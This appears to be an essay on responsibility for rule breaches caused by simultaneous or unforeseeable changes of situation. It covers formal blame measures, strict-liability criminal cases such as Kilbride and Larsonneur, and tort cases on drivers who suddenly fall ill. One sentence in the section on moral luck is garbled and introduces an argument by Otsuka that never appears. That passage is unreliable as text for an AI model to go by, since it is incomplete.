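# Responsibility for Rule Violations Caused by Simultaneous or Unforeseeable Changes of Situation

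## Rules, changing situations and the kinds of responsibility

Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists all face a version of the same problem. When someone breaks a rule without choosing to, because the situation changed as they acted or in a way they could not have foreseen, they must decide who is responsible for the violation and what that person owes before and after it. The problem also arises with machines. An automated car or a game-playing program acts many times a minute among things it does not control, and some of its actions will lead to violations it did not select.

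A small gallery, for example, is allowed to hold at most fifty visitors. Forty-nine are inside, and a counter at each of the two doors shows the number. Two people arrive at opposite doors at the same moment, read 49, and walk in, which brings the total to fifty-one. Neither would have entered if the counter had shown 50, and neither could see the other, but the gallery is over its limit and somebody has to leave.

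### One step at a time

An agent (anyone or anything that picks actions) observes the current situation, or state, and picks an action. Other agents pick theirs in the same step, and the next state depends on all of these actions and on what happens in the environment. Only then can anyone check the result against the rule. The change from one state to the next is called a state transition, and the agent's action is only one of its causes.

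The formal literature includes this in its basic models. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) uses a function that takes the current state and everyone's actions and returns a probability for each possible next state. *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning* (Adam and Eiter, 2025) leaves out the probabilities and gives each state-action pair a set of possible next states. In the gallery, "enter" at 49 leads to 50 or 51, and the visitor does not decide which.

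A breach is an unchosen violation if the agent did not choose it, given what it could know when it acted. Unchosen violations can arise in several ways, which sometimes overlap.

A simultaneous transition takes effect in the same step as the agent's action, so the agent cannot respond to it first. Adam and Eiter's example is a board game in which a gardener crosses a grid while frogs hop at random, one cell per step. Sharing a cell with a frog kills the frog, and a rule forbids killing. The gardener can step into an empty cell just as a frog lands there, much as a Pac-Man program can eat a ghost at the instant the ghost becomes forbidden. The gardener knows that frogs hop, but it cannot react to a hop that happens during its own step.

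When a transition is unforeseeable, the agent lacks the information needed to avoid the violation. For example, a driver parks legally on Friday and leaves town. On Saturday a water main bursts, and the city immediately bans parking on that street. The driver had hours to move the car before the ban but no reason to think of doing so.

A forced violation is a breach that occurs when every available action breaks a rule. For example, a nurse alone on a ward has two patients in separate rooms, and the hospital forbids leaving either one unattended. Even a nurse who fully understands the situation cannot comply with the rule.

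### What kind of rule it is

Whether the two visitors broke a rule depends on how the gallery wrote it. "Do not enter when the counter shows 50" is a rule on actions, and both of them kept it. "No more than fifty people inside" is a rule on states, and they broke it together. People can nearly always keep a rule on actions if they pay attention, but the bad result may happen anyway. A rule on states targets the result directly, but careful people will sometimes break it.

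Rules also differ in when they bind. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler work with agents that learn from numerical rewards and punishments, and define each obligation by the condition that violates it. A punctual obligation has the form "when β, then α", and is violated by β without α. A maintenance obligation requires α to hold in every state from some trigger until a deadline. An achievement obligation requires only that α come true at some point before the deadline. The gallery's limit is a maintenance obligation that runs from opening to closing time, whereas "deliver the parcel by noon" is an achievement obligation. A courier who meets a closed road at ten can still try another, but a single state without α breaks a maintenance obligation.

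Contrary-to-duty obligations come into force when someone violates another rule. One example is "If there are more than fifty inside, the last to arrive must leave." Another is the duty to restore compliance, which requires ending or repairing a breach whoever caused it. In Neufeld and colleagues' system, a maintenance obligation can produce a new violation at each step while the breach lasts. This way of counting suits the gallery well, because the visitors did not choose the first second of overcrowding but did choose what followed if both saw 51 on the counter and stayed for an hour.

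### Five questions, four verdicts

The same five questions apply to every case of this sort:

1. Did the agent's action help to cause the breach?
2. Could the agent have acted otherwise and so avoided it?
3. Could the agent have known that, at the time?
4. Was there prior fault, that is, an earlier avoidable choice that put the agent where it could no longer avoid the breach?
5. What did the agent do next?

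Each kind of verdict depends on different answers to these questions. Recording non-compliance requires none of them, so if the counter shows 51, the log should too. Causal responsibility requires only a yes to the first question. Blame requires more, at least an alternative that the agent could have known about, or else prior fault. Legal liability is whatever a legal system attaches consequences to, and it can differ from blame, as in strict liability offences, where the prosecution need not prove a guilty mind on every element. In the gallery, the log entry is correct and both visitors are causes of the violation. Hardly anyone would blame them, and any fine may well go to the owner, even though the owner was at home.

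### Responsibility and blame as numbers

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, treat the first question as a matter of degree. An agent's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome would depend on that agent's action. If the action is not a cause of the outcome, the degree is 0. When a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each supporter could have reversed the result alone, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. After an 11–0 win, five other voters would have to switch first, so each supporter's degree is 1/6.

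This gives an awkward result in the gallery example, where the absence of any one of the fifty-one people inside would have kept the number within the limit. Each person therefore has degree 1, including the forty-nine who were already looking at the pictures, so causal responsibility alone settles very little.

Chockler and Halpern's second notion, the degree of blame, is the agent's expected degree of responsibility over the situations the agent thought possible before acting. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, only one of their rifles holds live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has responsibility 1 for the death and the other nine have 0, but all ten have blame 1/10. A gallery visitor who put the chance of someone entering by the other door at one in ten would also have blame 1/10.

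How much blame someone bears depends on which beliefs are used to assess it. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it endangers patients with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is zero given their actual beliefs, but high given the beliefs they ought to have had, since the danger is well documented. The definition works with either set of beliefs, and most real disputes about foreseeability are about which set to use.

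Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, compare the action the agent took, a, with each alternative, a′. Let δ be the amount by which a made the bad outcome more probable than a′ would have (or zero, if it did not), and let c be the cost of an action to the agent. Then

blameworthiness of a relative to a′ = δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

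where N is a number larger than any of the costs, and a larger N means that costs excuse less. The agent's overall blameworthiness is the highest value over all the alternatives. The cost term is there for cases like that of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by dying himself. Bob's inaction made all the difference to Tom's death, and few people would blame him. On beliefs, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner take a firm line about a driver who has had several beers and runs over a pedestrian: the driver's own low estimate of the danger should not be the one that counts. That is prior fault entering through the choice of probabilities.

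### Could have prevented it, and knew how

Another line of work defines blame without degrees, by whether the agent had the power to prevent the outcome. In *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2018), an agent or group is blamable for an outcome if it happened and they had an action that would have prevented it whatever the others did. The definition has no condition about knowledge.

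Naumov and Tao added a knowledge condition within months, in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (2018). In their example, a self-driving truck loses its brakes as it nears a junction, and a woman is driving a car towards the same junction. She must slow down if the truck is fast and speed up if it is slow, but she cannot tell its speed. She slows down, the truck is slow, and they collide. Speeding up would have prevented the crash. But under the revised definition she is blamable only if a single action would have prevented it in every situation she could not distinguish from the real one. Neither slowing down nor speeding up would have done so, so she is not blamable. If the car had a radio that received the truck's exact speed, the car would be blamable for the same manoeuvre.

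This is the most useful idea in the formal literature for unforeseeable changes, but it is too strict in the gallery case. Each visitor knew that staying outside was certain to keep the limit, so long as only one other person could come in. The definition therefore makes both blamable, however unlikely the coincidence was. But a person can know a safe action without having good reason to take it, and judging whether they had good reason requires the probabilities and costs used in the previous accounts.

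Simultaneous decisions can create a responsibility gap, an outcome for which nobody is responsible under a given definition. Shi (2023), in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, considers a prisoner in Montana whose release needs both a recommendation from a board and the governor's consent. If the board moves first and recommends release but the governor refuses, the governor is responsible for the continued imprisonment, because at that point the governor alone could have ended it. If the governor moves first and consents but the board refuses, the board is responsible. If they decide at the same moment in separate rooms, neither can guarantee release, so by this test neither is responsible when the prisoner is not released. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) has a similar case, a nuclear strike that the President cannot guarantee because two officers must turn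 their keys together.

### Two cars on snow

Mu and Najib avoid the gap by dividing responsibility. Two automated cars, A1 and A2, approach an uncontrolled junction in snow, and each must decide whether to brake without knowing what the other will do. If neither stops, they crash. A car that brakes still slides with probability 0.2 for A1 and 0.6 for A2.

Suppose neither brakes, so that a crash is certain. If A1 had driven on and A2 had done its best to avoid a crash, the probability would have been 0.6. With the roles exchanged it would have been 0.2. If both had braked it would have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Mu and Najib divide the responsibility by the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages the difference a participant makes over every order in which the participants could join in:

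A1's share = ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64

A2's share = ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The shares add up to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 belongs to the snow. Mu and Najib work out this case, and the same formula gives the other three combinations:

| What the cars do | Chance of a crash | A1's share | A2's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither brakes | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Only A2 brakes | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0 |
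| Only A1 brakes | 0.20 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Both brake | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows a purely unchosen violation. Both cars act correctly but may still crash, and no one is responsible.

These figures also match Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's. If A1 drives on, thinking that A2 is equally likely to brake or not, the chance of a crash is 0.8, compared with 0.16 if A1 brakes. The difference is again 0.64. If braking costs A1 one unit more than driving on and N is 10, blameworthiness falls to about 0.58.

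The first row has an uncomfortable result, however, in that A1 gets the larger share because it is better at stopping. If A2 slides only because its owner put off buying winter tyres, that neglect has reduced A2's share, since each car would have 0.48 if A2's tyres were as good as A1's. The remedy is to start the analysis earlier, at the choice of tyres. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) does something close to this. Its definition covers the whole course of play and includes any point at which the agent, given what it knew then, could still have prevented the outcome. Prior fault occurs at such a point, before the final step.

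Sometimes the person with the relevant knowledge is not the one who could act. *Duty to Warn in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2019) discusses the killing of Tatiana by a man named Poddar. Her university knew enough about his state to estimate when he might attack, so it knew that her parents could have saved her by taking her away at the right time. The parents did not know this, and the university failed to warn them. Anyone who oversees an agent and has better information than the agent can fail in the same way.

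### Ought implies can, and moral luck

The second question rests on the old principle that "ought" implies "can". *I Ought, Therefore I Can* (Vranas, 2007) defends a version on which an agent has an obligation at a given time only to do what the agent has the ability and opportunity to do at that time. This principle excuses less than one might expect. It does not excuse the two gallery visitors, who were able to wait outside; their excuse is ignorance. The nurse can attend to either patient, so each duty survives separately, and only the duty to attend to both at once disappears. Because the principle is tied to a time, it also leaves room for an earlier obligation to avoid getting into such a situation. Critics who reject the principle point out that people apologise for promises they became unable to keep. It is perhaps best treated as a principle about guidance. Telling the nurse to be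 in two rooms makes no sense, but we can still say that neither patient should have been alone.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel raised a harder problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004, revised 2025) explains it, the principle that we should judge people morally only for what depends on factors under their control conflicts with our habit of judging them for what depends on factors outside it. Suppose two drivers forget to have their brakes checked and the brakes of both cars fail, but a child is in the road in front of only one of them. Most of us judge that driver more harshly, though both did the same thing.

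The best argument for judging by outcomes, to my mind's nearest equivalent in the literature, is Michael Otsuka's.

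## Offences committed without an act

The two drivers whose brakes failed had at least neglected something, but criminal courts have also convicted several defendants who were following the rule until somebody else changed the situation. Most of these offences are minor ones of strict liability, so ignorance of the change is no defence. The defendant has to argue instead that he did not do what the offence prohibits, or that he did not act at all.

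### The missing warrant

A New Zealand motorist named Kilbride parked his car with a current warrant of fitness on it, the certificate that a vehicle has passed its inspection. When he returned, the warrant was gone and he found a traffic offence notice on the windscreen. A court convicted him of operating a vehicle that did not display a current warrant, and he appealed. Woodhouse J decided the appeal in *Kilbride v Lake* (1962), and the English Court of Appeal later quoted his reasoning at length in *Robinson-Pierre v R* (2013), a case about a dog attack.

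The prosecution argued that Kilbride's knowledge and intentions were irrelevant because this offence did not require a guilty mind, or mens rea. Woodhouse J accepted that such offences exist, but he thought the argument about mens rea had obscured the real issue. The prosecution must show that the defendant was responsible for the physical part of the offence, the actus reus, before any question about the defendant's state of mind arises.

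Woodhouse J then reasoned that leaving the car on the road was a continuing act, which went on after Kilbride walked away. But the warrant was in place when he left, so nothing was unlawful then. The situation became unlawful only when some outside cause removed the warrant, so the most anyone could hold against Kilbride was failing to replace it at once. The judge held that a person is criminally responsible for an omission only if "there was some other course open to him". Kilbride had no other course, so he had committed no offence.

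If Kilbride had instead driven into town with a warrant that had expired the day before, honestly believing it had a month to run, he would have been as unaware of the breach as he was in the real case. But he would have been driving a car with an expired warrant, and his ignorance would have been no defence to a strict liability charge. In the real case, the prosecution could not point to any conduct of his that led to the warrant's being missing. His defence therefore holds even when the prosecution does not have to prove a guilty mind.

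The distinction between ignorance and inability is less clear than the judgment suggests. Nothing physically prevented Kilbride from going back to the car. He stayed away because he had no idea that anything was wrong, so what the judgment treats as inability was really ignorance. Woodhouse J more or less concedes this when he says that the missing warrant was outside Kilbride's "conduct, knowledge or control". Perhaps the best way to keep the distinction is to separate mistakes that a check would have corrected from changes that no reasonable check would have revealed. The driver with the expired warrant could have read the date, whereas Kilbride would have had to stand guard over his car to notice that the warrant had gone.

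English judges were stricter in *Strowger v John* (1974), where they upheld a driver's conviction. He had fixed a current excise licence to the inside of his windscreen, but it somehow came loose and fell to the floor while he was away. Lord Widgery said that the car and its accessories remained under the driver's control even in his absence, though he left open what should happen if a thief had broken in and taken the licence. Kilbride and Strowger had both left a valid certificate on display when they walked away; the difference is that a firmer fixing might have kept Strowger's licence up.

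### Convicted of being somewhere

Larsonneur would have been acquitted under Woodhouse J's principle. She was a French national who had permission to be in the United Kingdom until the authorities ordered her to leave by 22 March 1933. She obeyed and went to the Irish Free State. The Irish authorities deported her, and on 21 April she arrived in police custody at Holyhead, where the British police arrested her. She was charged with being an alien "found" in the United Kingdom without leave to land. Her counsel argued that she had not landed, because a force beyond her control had landed her. In *R v Larsonneur* (1933) Lord Hewart, the Lord Chief Justice, accepted the Crown's submission that how she came to be there was irrelevant, and upheld her conviction.

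In *Winzar v Chief Constable of Kent* (1983), police took a drunk man from a hospital to the highway outside. The court upheld his conviction for being found drunk in the highway.

Both offences are rules on states, like the gallery's limit of fifty visitors. Such a rule can be sensible if it penalises someone who controls the state, as the gallery's owner does by deciding how to count visitors and staff the doors. Here the police moved the defendants and controlled where they were, but the defendants received the penalty.

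Not every court has accepted a conviction where the police caused part of the offence. In *H, R (on the application of) v Crown Prosecution Service*, the magistrates had found that the appellant was drunk outside a public house but became disorderly only when the police intervened. The judge held that a drunk person who becomes disorderly after an unjustified arrest does not commit the offence of being drunk and disorderly.

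The criminal lawyer David Ormerod has argued that even an offence of being in a certain state should require proof that the defendant either caused the state or failed to end it when that was possible. The Court of Appeal quoted this in 2013 and said that many would support it, but held that Parliament can create offences that need no causal link between the defendant and the forbidden state. The only question is whether Parliament meant to do so in a particular Act. English courts can therefore use Woodhouse J's principle to interpret a statute, but not to override a clear one.

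### How much an act requirement can do

Textbooks usually object to these convictions by citing the voluntary act requirement, the principle that nobody is guilty of a crime without a voluntary act or a culpable failure to act. In *Action, the Act Requirement and Criminal Liability* (2010), Duff calls the requirement something of a commonplace and notes that writers extend it to strict liability offences too. In *Rethinking the Act Requirement* (2022), Husak reports that American commentators express no reservations about it, while a handful of British ones, including Duff, are more sceptical.

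Child (2020), in *Defence of a basic voluntary act requirement in criminal law*, keeps the requirement by making it very modest. A defendant must have voluntarily moved her body, or voluntarily failed to move it, in the way the offence specifies. Larsonneur meets this test because nobody picked her up and carried her. Child still thinks her conviction was wrong because the police forced her into an illegal position, but argues that a defence such as duress should address this. Child contrasts the American case of *Martin v State*, in which officers did carry the defendant and an appeal court quashed the conviction.

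One objection is that such a modest requirement excludes almost nothing, since everybody is always either moving or not moving. Child quotes an example in which legislators want to punish people for imagining the king's death. When told that this would violate the act requirement, they limit the offence to people who had also been eating. Child replies that the voluntary conduct must be properly linked to the rest of the offence, and that eating has no such link with treason. Child does not say exactly what the link should consist of.

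I would not be surprised if most lawyers felt that this is where the real work gets done.

 

Kilbride voluntarily parked the car and stayed away from it, so he satisfies Child's requirement as easily as Larsonneur does. But the prosecution lacked a connection between either of those things and the missing warrant. The same connection matters in possession cases. If someone slips an illicit item into a woman's bag, Child regards her failure to get rid of it as voluntary and says her lack of knowledge should excuse her. Lack of knowledge is no defence to a strict liability charge, so she too needs the court to require such a connection.

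### The dog and the broken door

On the morning of 22 March 2012, police officers with a search warrant broke open the front door of Symieon Robinson-Pierre's house in east London. His pit bull terrier came down the stairs and attacked one officer inside the house and another in the front garden. It then followed the retreating officers into the street and injured three more. When the police arrested Robinson-Pierre, he told them, "It's not the dog's fault. You should have knocked." He received 22 months in prison.

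Under the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, the owner of a dog that is dangerously out of control in a public place commits an offence, and a more serious one if the dog injures somebody. The trial judge told the jury that it made no difference whether the dog got out through the owner's fault or through somebody else's action. On that reading liability was absolute, meaning that even proof of all reasonable care would not remove it. (Judges do not use the word consistently. The court in *Strowger* called the licence offence "absolute" and meant only that it required no guilty mind.)

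The Court of Appeal agreed that liability was strict but not that it was absolute. The Act gives a defence to an owner who has left the dog with someone he reasonably believes to be fit to look after it. The judges reasoned that Parliament therefore cannot have meant owners to be liable however the situation arose, and must have assumed that somebody would normally be in a position to control the dog. They concluded that the prosecution must prove an act or omission by the defendant, "with or without fault", that to a more than minimal degree caused or permitted the dog to be dangerously out of control in public.

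This requirement is easy to meet, because the contribution need not be careless or the main cause. Robinson-Pierre won his appeal, but the judges thought that a properly directed jury would probably have convicted him, because he made no attempt to control the dog between its escape from the house and its arrival in the street. They quashed the convictions because the trial judge had told the jury that his conduct was irrelevant. He had chosen not to give evidence on that basis, so he never had the chance to answer the accusation. The police caused the escape, but the owner may still have had a duty to restore compliance during the few moments the dog was in the garden.

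He had also pleaded guilty to possessing a prohibited dog, but that may not settle the matter, even though there would have been no attack without the dog. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Hughes* (2013), which the Court of Appeal discussed. Hughes was driving faultlessly but without insurance when a driver under the influence of heroin veered into his camper van and died. The prosecution charged him with causing death by driving while uninsured. The Supreme Court held that this offence required some fault in his driving that contributed to the death, and that driving when he had no right to be on the road was a separate and far less serious offence. The dog offence does not contain the word "causes", so *Hughes* does not govern it directly, but the reasoning suggests caution about treating any earlier offence as enough to make a person responsible for a later harm.

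### Precautions and proof

The usual argument for strict liability is that it makes people careful. That argument works well for *Ezeemo* (2012), an earlier case on the export of waste, in which the court held that people involved in a shipment could be guilty without knowing that the container held waste. A carrier who risks conviction has a good reason to check what is in the containers, and usually can.

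The argument that the defendant could have avoided the offence works much less well for Kilbride. He could have stayed with his car or kept it off public roads, but no regulator wants motorists to do either, and a spare warrant in the glovebox would have been no use while he was away. Larsonneur could perhaps have chosen a country less likely to deport her. Winzar could have drunk less, but taking care to stay off the highway would not have helped him once the police decided to take him out of the hospital. Only Robinson-Pierre had real options, such as muzzling his dog, closing an inner door or keeping a different dog.

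Once people have taken every reasonable precaution, the threat of punishment for what still goes wrong can only push them to take unreasonable ones or give up the activity. A legislature may want people to give up keeping pit bulls, but it can hardly want them to give up having children. Yet English parents commit an offence if their child fails to attend school regularly, whatever efforts they have made. In a case cited by Child, the court held a parent liable despite the risk of violence from the truanting son.

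Defenders of strict liability reply that, whatever a particular defendant could have done, accepting Kilbride's excuse would let every motorist without a warrant say that somebody took it, and the officer who finds the car can hardly prove otherwise. Defendants hold most of the evidence about what precautions they took. These offences are also numerous. *Defences to Strict Liability Offences in Singapore and Malaysia* (1985) reports that the Law Reform Commission of Canada counted about 30,000 in federal law in 1974, and on average another 30,000 in each province. Inquiring into the defendant's mind in every prosecution, defenders argue, would take up a lot of court time and let many careless people go.

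Some defenders add that the fines are small and carry no stigma. The 1985 article disputes this, noting that Singapore had just set a minimum sentence of five years in prison for unlawful possession of firearms, a strict liability offence.

The argument about proof is a good reason to make defendants produce the evidence, but it gives little reason to convict them once the evidence is in. The facts in *Kilbride* were agreed, and in *Larsonneur* and *Winzar* the police knew how the defendants came to be where they were found because the police had brought them there.

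The Supreme Court of Canada adopted a compromise along these lines in *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978), in which a city was charged with water pollution. Dickson J, writing for a unanimous court, weighed the claims of potential victims against "a generally held revulsion against punishment of the morally innocent" and divided offences into three classes. For crimes in the full sense, the prosecution must prove a guilty mind. For strict liability offences, it need prove only the forbidden act, but defendants can avoid liability by showing, on the balance of probabilities, that they took all reasonable care. This due diligence defence also covers reasonable mistakes about the facts. For absolute liability offences, the act is enough for conviction, however much care the defendant took. Canadian courts presume that a regulatory offence belongs in the strict class unless the legislature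 has clearly indicated otherwise.

The judges of Ceylon had reached a similar position in 1955, in the case of a baker who sold an underweight loaf believing it weighed the full sixteen ounces. Five of them held that the penal code's defence of mistake applied to every statutory offence. The classification of an offence can greatly affect the outcome of a case. When a driver in Quebec blamed a speeding charge on a faulty speedometer, the dispute over how to classify the offence reached the Quebec Court of Appeal.

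Due diligence and the English causal test can lead to different results. Suppose a careful owner ties up a dog with a new chain that has a hidden flaw, and the chain snaps. The owner has arguably contributed to the escape by choosing that chain, which is enough under the English test even without fault. In Canada the owner would have a good defence of due diligence. Kilbride would avoid liability under either approach. Strowger's liability in Canada would depend on how well he had fixed his licence to the windscreen.

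Where the change was unforeseeable, the due diligence defence is vulnerable to hindsight. After an accident, it is easy to name a precaution that would have prevented it, and that precaution then looks like one any careful person would have taken. *The Due Diligence Defence*, an article in the *Alberta Law Review*, criticises the use of hindsight in recent Canadian decisions and contrasts it with the task facing businesses, which have to design their safety systems for events that nobody has yet seen. The test is fair only if the court judges the defendant by what they could have known at the time.

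### When an earlier choice restores liability

Tifaga had overstayed his permission to be in New Zealand. The authorities ordered him to leave, but he had no money for the fare, and he relied on *Kilbride* to argue that he could not be guilty of failing to do the impossible. In *Tifaga v Department of Labour* (1980), the New Zealand Court of Appeal, with Woodhouse himself on the bench, rejected the argument. Tifaga could have avoided the offence with due diligence, because he should have made sure he had enough money to get home in case he had to leave.

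This may be hard on a man who never earned enough to save for the fare. But the court identified something he could have done earlier about a risk that any temporary visitor can foresee, and his failure to do it was prior fault. Lord Hewart identified no such fault in *Larsonneur*, and did not need to look for any because he had ruled that the circumstances of her return were irrelevant.

In *A More Modest Principle of Voluntariness*, Plaxton thinks that most convictions for seemingly involuntary conduct resemble Tifaga's, in that the defendants had typically made an earlier decision that left them unable to comply. Plaxton sees the voluntariness principle as part of the idea of guiding people by law, much as "ought implies can" makes most sense as a principle about guidance. For example, a legislature can guide a man to save for a plane ticket, even though nobody can guide him to board the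 plane once he has no money.

Drivers who fall asleep are the standard example. In *R v Scarth* (1945), a Queensland case, a driver fell asleep on a country road at night and killed three men. The jury convicted him of manslaughter after the judge told them that sleep in itself was no defence. The appeal court ordered a new trial because the jury should have considered how he came to fall asleep. He was criminally liable if he had felt drowsy and carried on driving, but not if he fell asleep without warning and a reasonably careful driver would not have expected it.

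Clark (1968), in *Automatism and Strict Liability*, points out a gap in this reasoning. English judges had said that an unconscious person at the wheel is not driving, so a driver who fell asleep was negligent while he was driving but was no longer driving when he hit someone. Courts ignore this gap when the charge involves negligence, and Clark suggests they can do so because a driver who feels sleepy can foresee the crash.

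The gap is harder to ignore with strict liability, because the prosecution does not have to prove negligence and so has no earlier fault to start from. Clark imagined a driver who felt dizzy after a blow on the head, decided to risk driving on and lost consciousness just before a halt sign. There was no authority on whether this driver committed the offence of failing to stop. Clark expected courts to convict him by tracing the failure back to his decision to drive on, and admitted that the reasoning was "undoubtedly tortuous".

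## Accident and strict liability in compensation law

Clark's dizzy driver risked a fine for passing a halt sign. If he had also hit a cyclist, she would have wanted compensation for her hospital bill, whether or not he had a good excuse. Tort law, which covers civil claims for injury and damage, determines who bears the cost of an accident that nobody chose. Usually a victim can recover only from someone who was negligent, meaning that they failed to take reasonable care. If the driver has a good excuse, the cyclist is therefore usually left with the loss.

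### Two drivers and two shops

On 25 April 1967, Thomas Jenner had an epileptic seizure while driving home from work and lost consciousness. His car went through the wall of a bicycle shop and injured Maxine Hammontree, who owned the shop with her husband.

Jenner knew he had epilepsy. He had suffered seizures in 1952 and 1953, but the drug he had taken since 1955 had controlled the condition. The Department of Motor Vehicles let him drive on probation and required regular reports from his doctor, who believed he could drive safely. He had no warning of the seizure.

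During the trial, the Hammontrees withdrew their claim of negligence. They asked the judge to instruct the jury on absolute liability, under which a driver who loses control because of a seizure or other health failure must pay for the damage, even if he had no warning. The judge refused and instructed the jury on negligence instead, and the jury found for Jenner. The California Court of Appeal upheld the verdict in *Hammontree v. Jenner* (1971).

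The judges relied partly on precedent. Since 1942, Californian courts had used negligence as the test in claims against drivers who suddenly fell ill, including cases of fainting, a heart attack and a sneeze. According to a 1948 decision, which the same court later quoted in *Bashi v. Wodarz* (1996), between an innocent passenger and an innocent fainting driver, "the former must suffer".

California already made manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products without proof of negligence. The Hammontrees argued that the same rule should apply to a driver with a dangerous condition, because only he knows about it and can foresee the danger. The judges saw "some degree of logic" in this but rejected it. They thought that manufacturers and retailers pay because they are in the business of supplying goods to the public, and that business should bear the cost of the injuries its defective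 goods cause. A man driving home from work is not in that business, and the judges did not think it enough that his insurer could afford to pay.

They also doubted that courts should make such a change. The California Supreme Court had refused to impose strict liability on a driver with defective brakes, because a new rule without detailed provisions would make the settlement of claims chaotic. If two drivers collide and neither is at fault, for example, a judge needs some way to decide which one pays the other. Only the legislature could enact a full compensation scheme.

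Finally, the proposed instruction would have covered a driver who had no reason to expect any illness. This was a fair criticism of the wording, but it did little to answer the case against Jenner, who knew he had epilepsy. The Hammontrees could have argued that his prior fault was driving at all, but that would have been hard to prove when his doctor and the licensing authority had both allowed it. Jenner could foresee that he might have a seizure one day, but not that he would have one on that particular journey, and he had kept the risk as low as his doctors knew how to.

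The English Court of Appeal dealt with another driver who hit a shop in *Mansfield and Another v Weetabix Limited and Another* (1997). Terence Tarleton was driving a lorry for Weetabix when he failed to take a bend. He did not know that he had a malignant insulinoma, a tumour that starves the brain by lowering blood sugar. His condition worsened gradually rather than causing a sudden blackout, and he had already had two minor incidents that day, according to e-lawresources' case summary, *Mansfield v Weetabix*.

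An earlier English decision, *Roberts v Ramsbottom* (1980), would probably have made Tarleton liable. The driver in that case had a stroke without realising it. The judge said that such a driver escapes liability only if his actions were "wholly beyond his control", and remains liable if he keeps some control, however imperfect. The Court of Appeal doubted this in *Mansfield*, where experts had testified that Tarleton's low blood sugar would have kept him from realising that he was unfit to drive. Leggatt LJ held that Tarleton had to drive only as well as a reasonably competent driver "unaware that he is or may be suffering from" such a condition, because ignoring the condition would impose strict liability, and "that is not the law".

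*Mansfield* therefore excuses someone who was conscious and driving badly, which *Hammontree* did not have to do, but Tarleton had even less reason than Jenner to expect trouble. Leggatt LJ's wording makes the driver's ignorance part of the standard of care, so read literally it would also excuse a man who ignored obvious symptoms. The Supreme Court of Bermuda's *Khamisi Tokunbo v Alan Robinson* (2022) avoids this problem by summarising *Mansfield* as the case of a driver who did not know of his illness and could not reasonably have known of it. Chockler and Halpern's doctor example involved the same choice between the beliefs people have and the beliefs they ought to have.

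Alan Robinson, the defendant in the Bermuda case, had blacked out twice before while walking. He felt dizzy while driving a friend's BMW, fastened his seatbelt and drove on, and the car ended up in a ditch. The judge held that he should have pulled over, took the seatbelt as a sign that he had recognised the danger, and ordered him to pay $35,000. New Zealand's Disputes Tribunal, in *ADZ v ZVZ* (2010), likewise expected particular care from a driver with diabetes, which needs close management.

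### Inevitable accident and sudden emergency

Defendants like Jenner sometimes plead inevitable accident, which means that reasonable care would not have prevented what happened. This plea adds almost nothing in a negligence claim, because the claimant already has to prove that the defendant's carelessness caused the damage. The New Hampshire Supreme Court even ruled in *Gagnon v. Crane* (1985) that instructing a jury on unavoidable accident is an error serious enough to overturn the verdict.

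The word "inevitable" is also too strong, since Jenner could have avoided the crash by not driving. The defence works only if the court asks what a reasonable driver would have done, and hindsight is as much of a danger here as in due diligence cases. An English judgment in the National Archives quotes Laws LJ's warning, from a 2008 case about a bus driver, that fine points worked out at leisure in a courtroom can turn the duty of care into something "more like a guarantee of the claimant's safety".

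The sudden emergency doctrine concerns drivers who had a moment to act. For example, a bus swings into a woman's lane and she swerves, which turns out to be the wrong choice. According to *The Sudden Emergency Doctrine in Florida*, courts have reasoned that such decisions rest largely on impulse or instinct. Courts therefore do not expect the judgement of someone with time to think, but the driver must still act as a reasonably careful person would in the same emergency.

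The Colorado Supreme Court set out the requirements of the sudden emergency doctrine in *Bedor v. Johnson* (2013), and then abolished it. Michael Johnson had hit a patch of icy snow near Telluride early one January morning, spun across the centre line and slid into Richard Bedor's car. The trial judge instructed the jury on the doctrine, and the jury found that Johnson was not negligent.

To get that instruction, a driver needed evidence that something sudden or unexpected had happened, that he had not caused it, and that he had responded deliberately. The majority thought that Johnson met none of these requirements. He drove that road regularly and knew that ice might be there. Some witnesses suggested that he was speeding, drunk or both, and losing control of a car is not a deliberate response. In an earlier case the same court had refused the instruction to a driver who had put her car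 into four-wheel drive before she skidded, because this showed that she expected ice.

Drivers cannot rely on the emergency doctrine if they created the emergency themselves, because otherwise they could use the results of their carelessness to excuse it. A speeding driver, for example, has less time to react to each bend. In the Mississippi case of *Knapp v. Stanford* (1980), the trial judge gave the emergency instruction for a driver who, by the other side's account, had been driving at 90 or 95 miles an hour just before he lost control at the edge of the road. North Carolina still uses the doctrine. According to the notes to its model instruction, the UNC School of Government's *Negligence Issue*, the emergency must come from something outside the driver's control. A road that has been wet all along does not qualify. The same idea of prior fault decided Tifaga's case, but here it applies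 to the seconds or minutes before a crash.

Colorado's judges dropped the separate instruction on emergencies for several reasons. Courts had developed it when any carelessness by injured people, however slight, barred their whole claim, so someone who swerved the wrong way could recover nothing. Colorado now reduces damages in proportion to fault, which removes most of that harshness. Under the ordinary instruction, jurors must already consider what a careful person would do "under the same or similar circumstances", which include an emergency.

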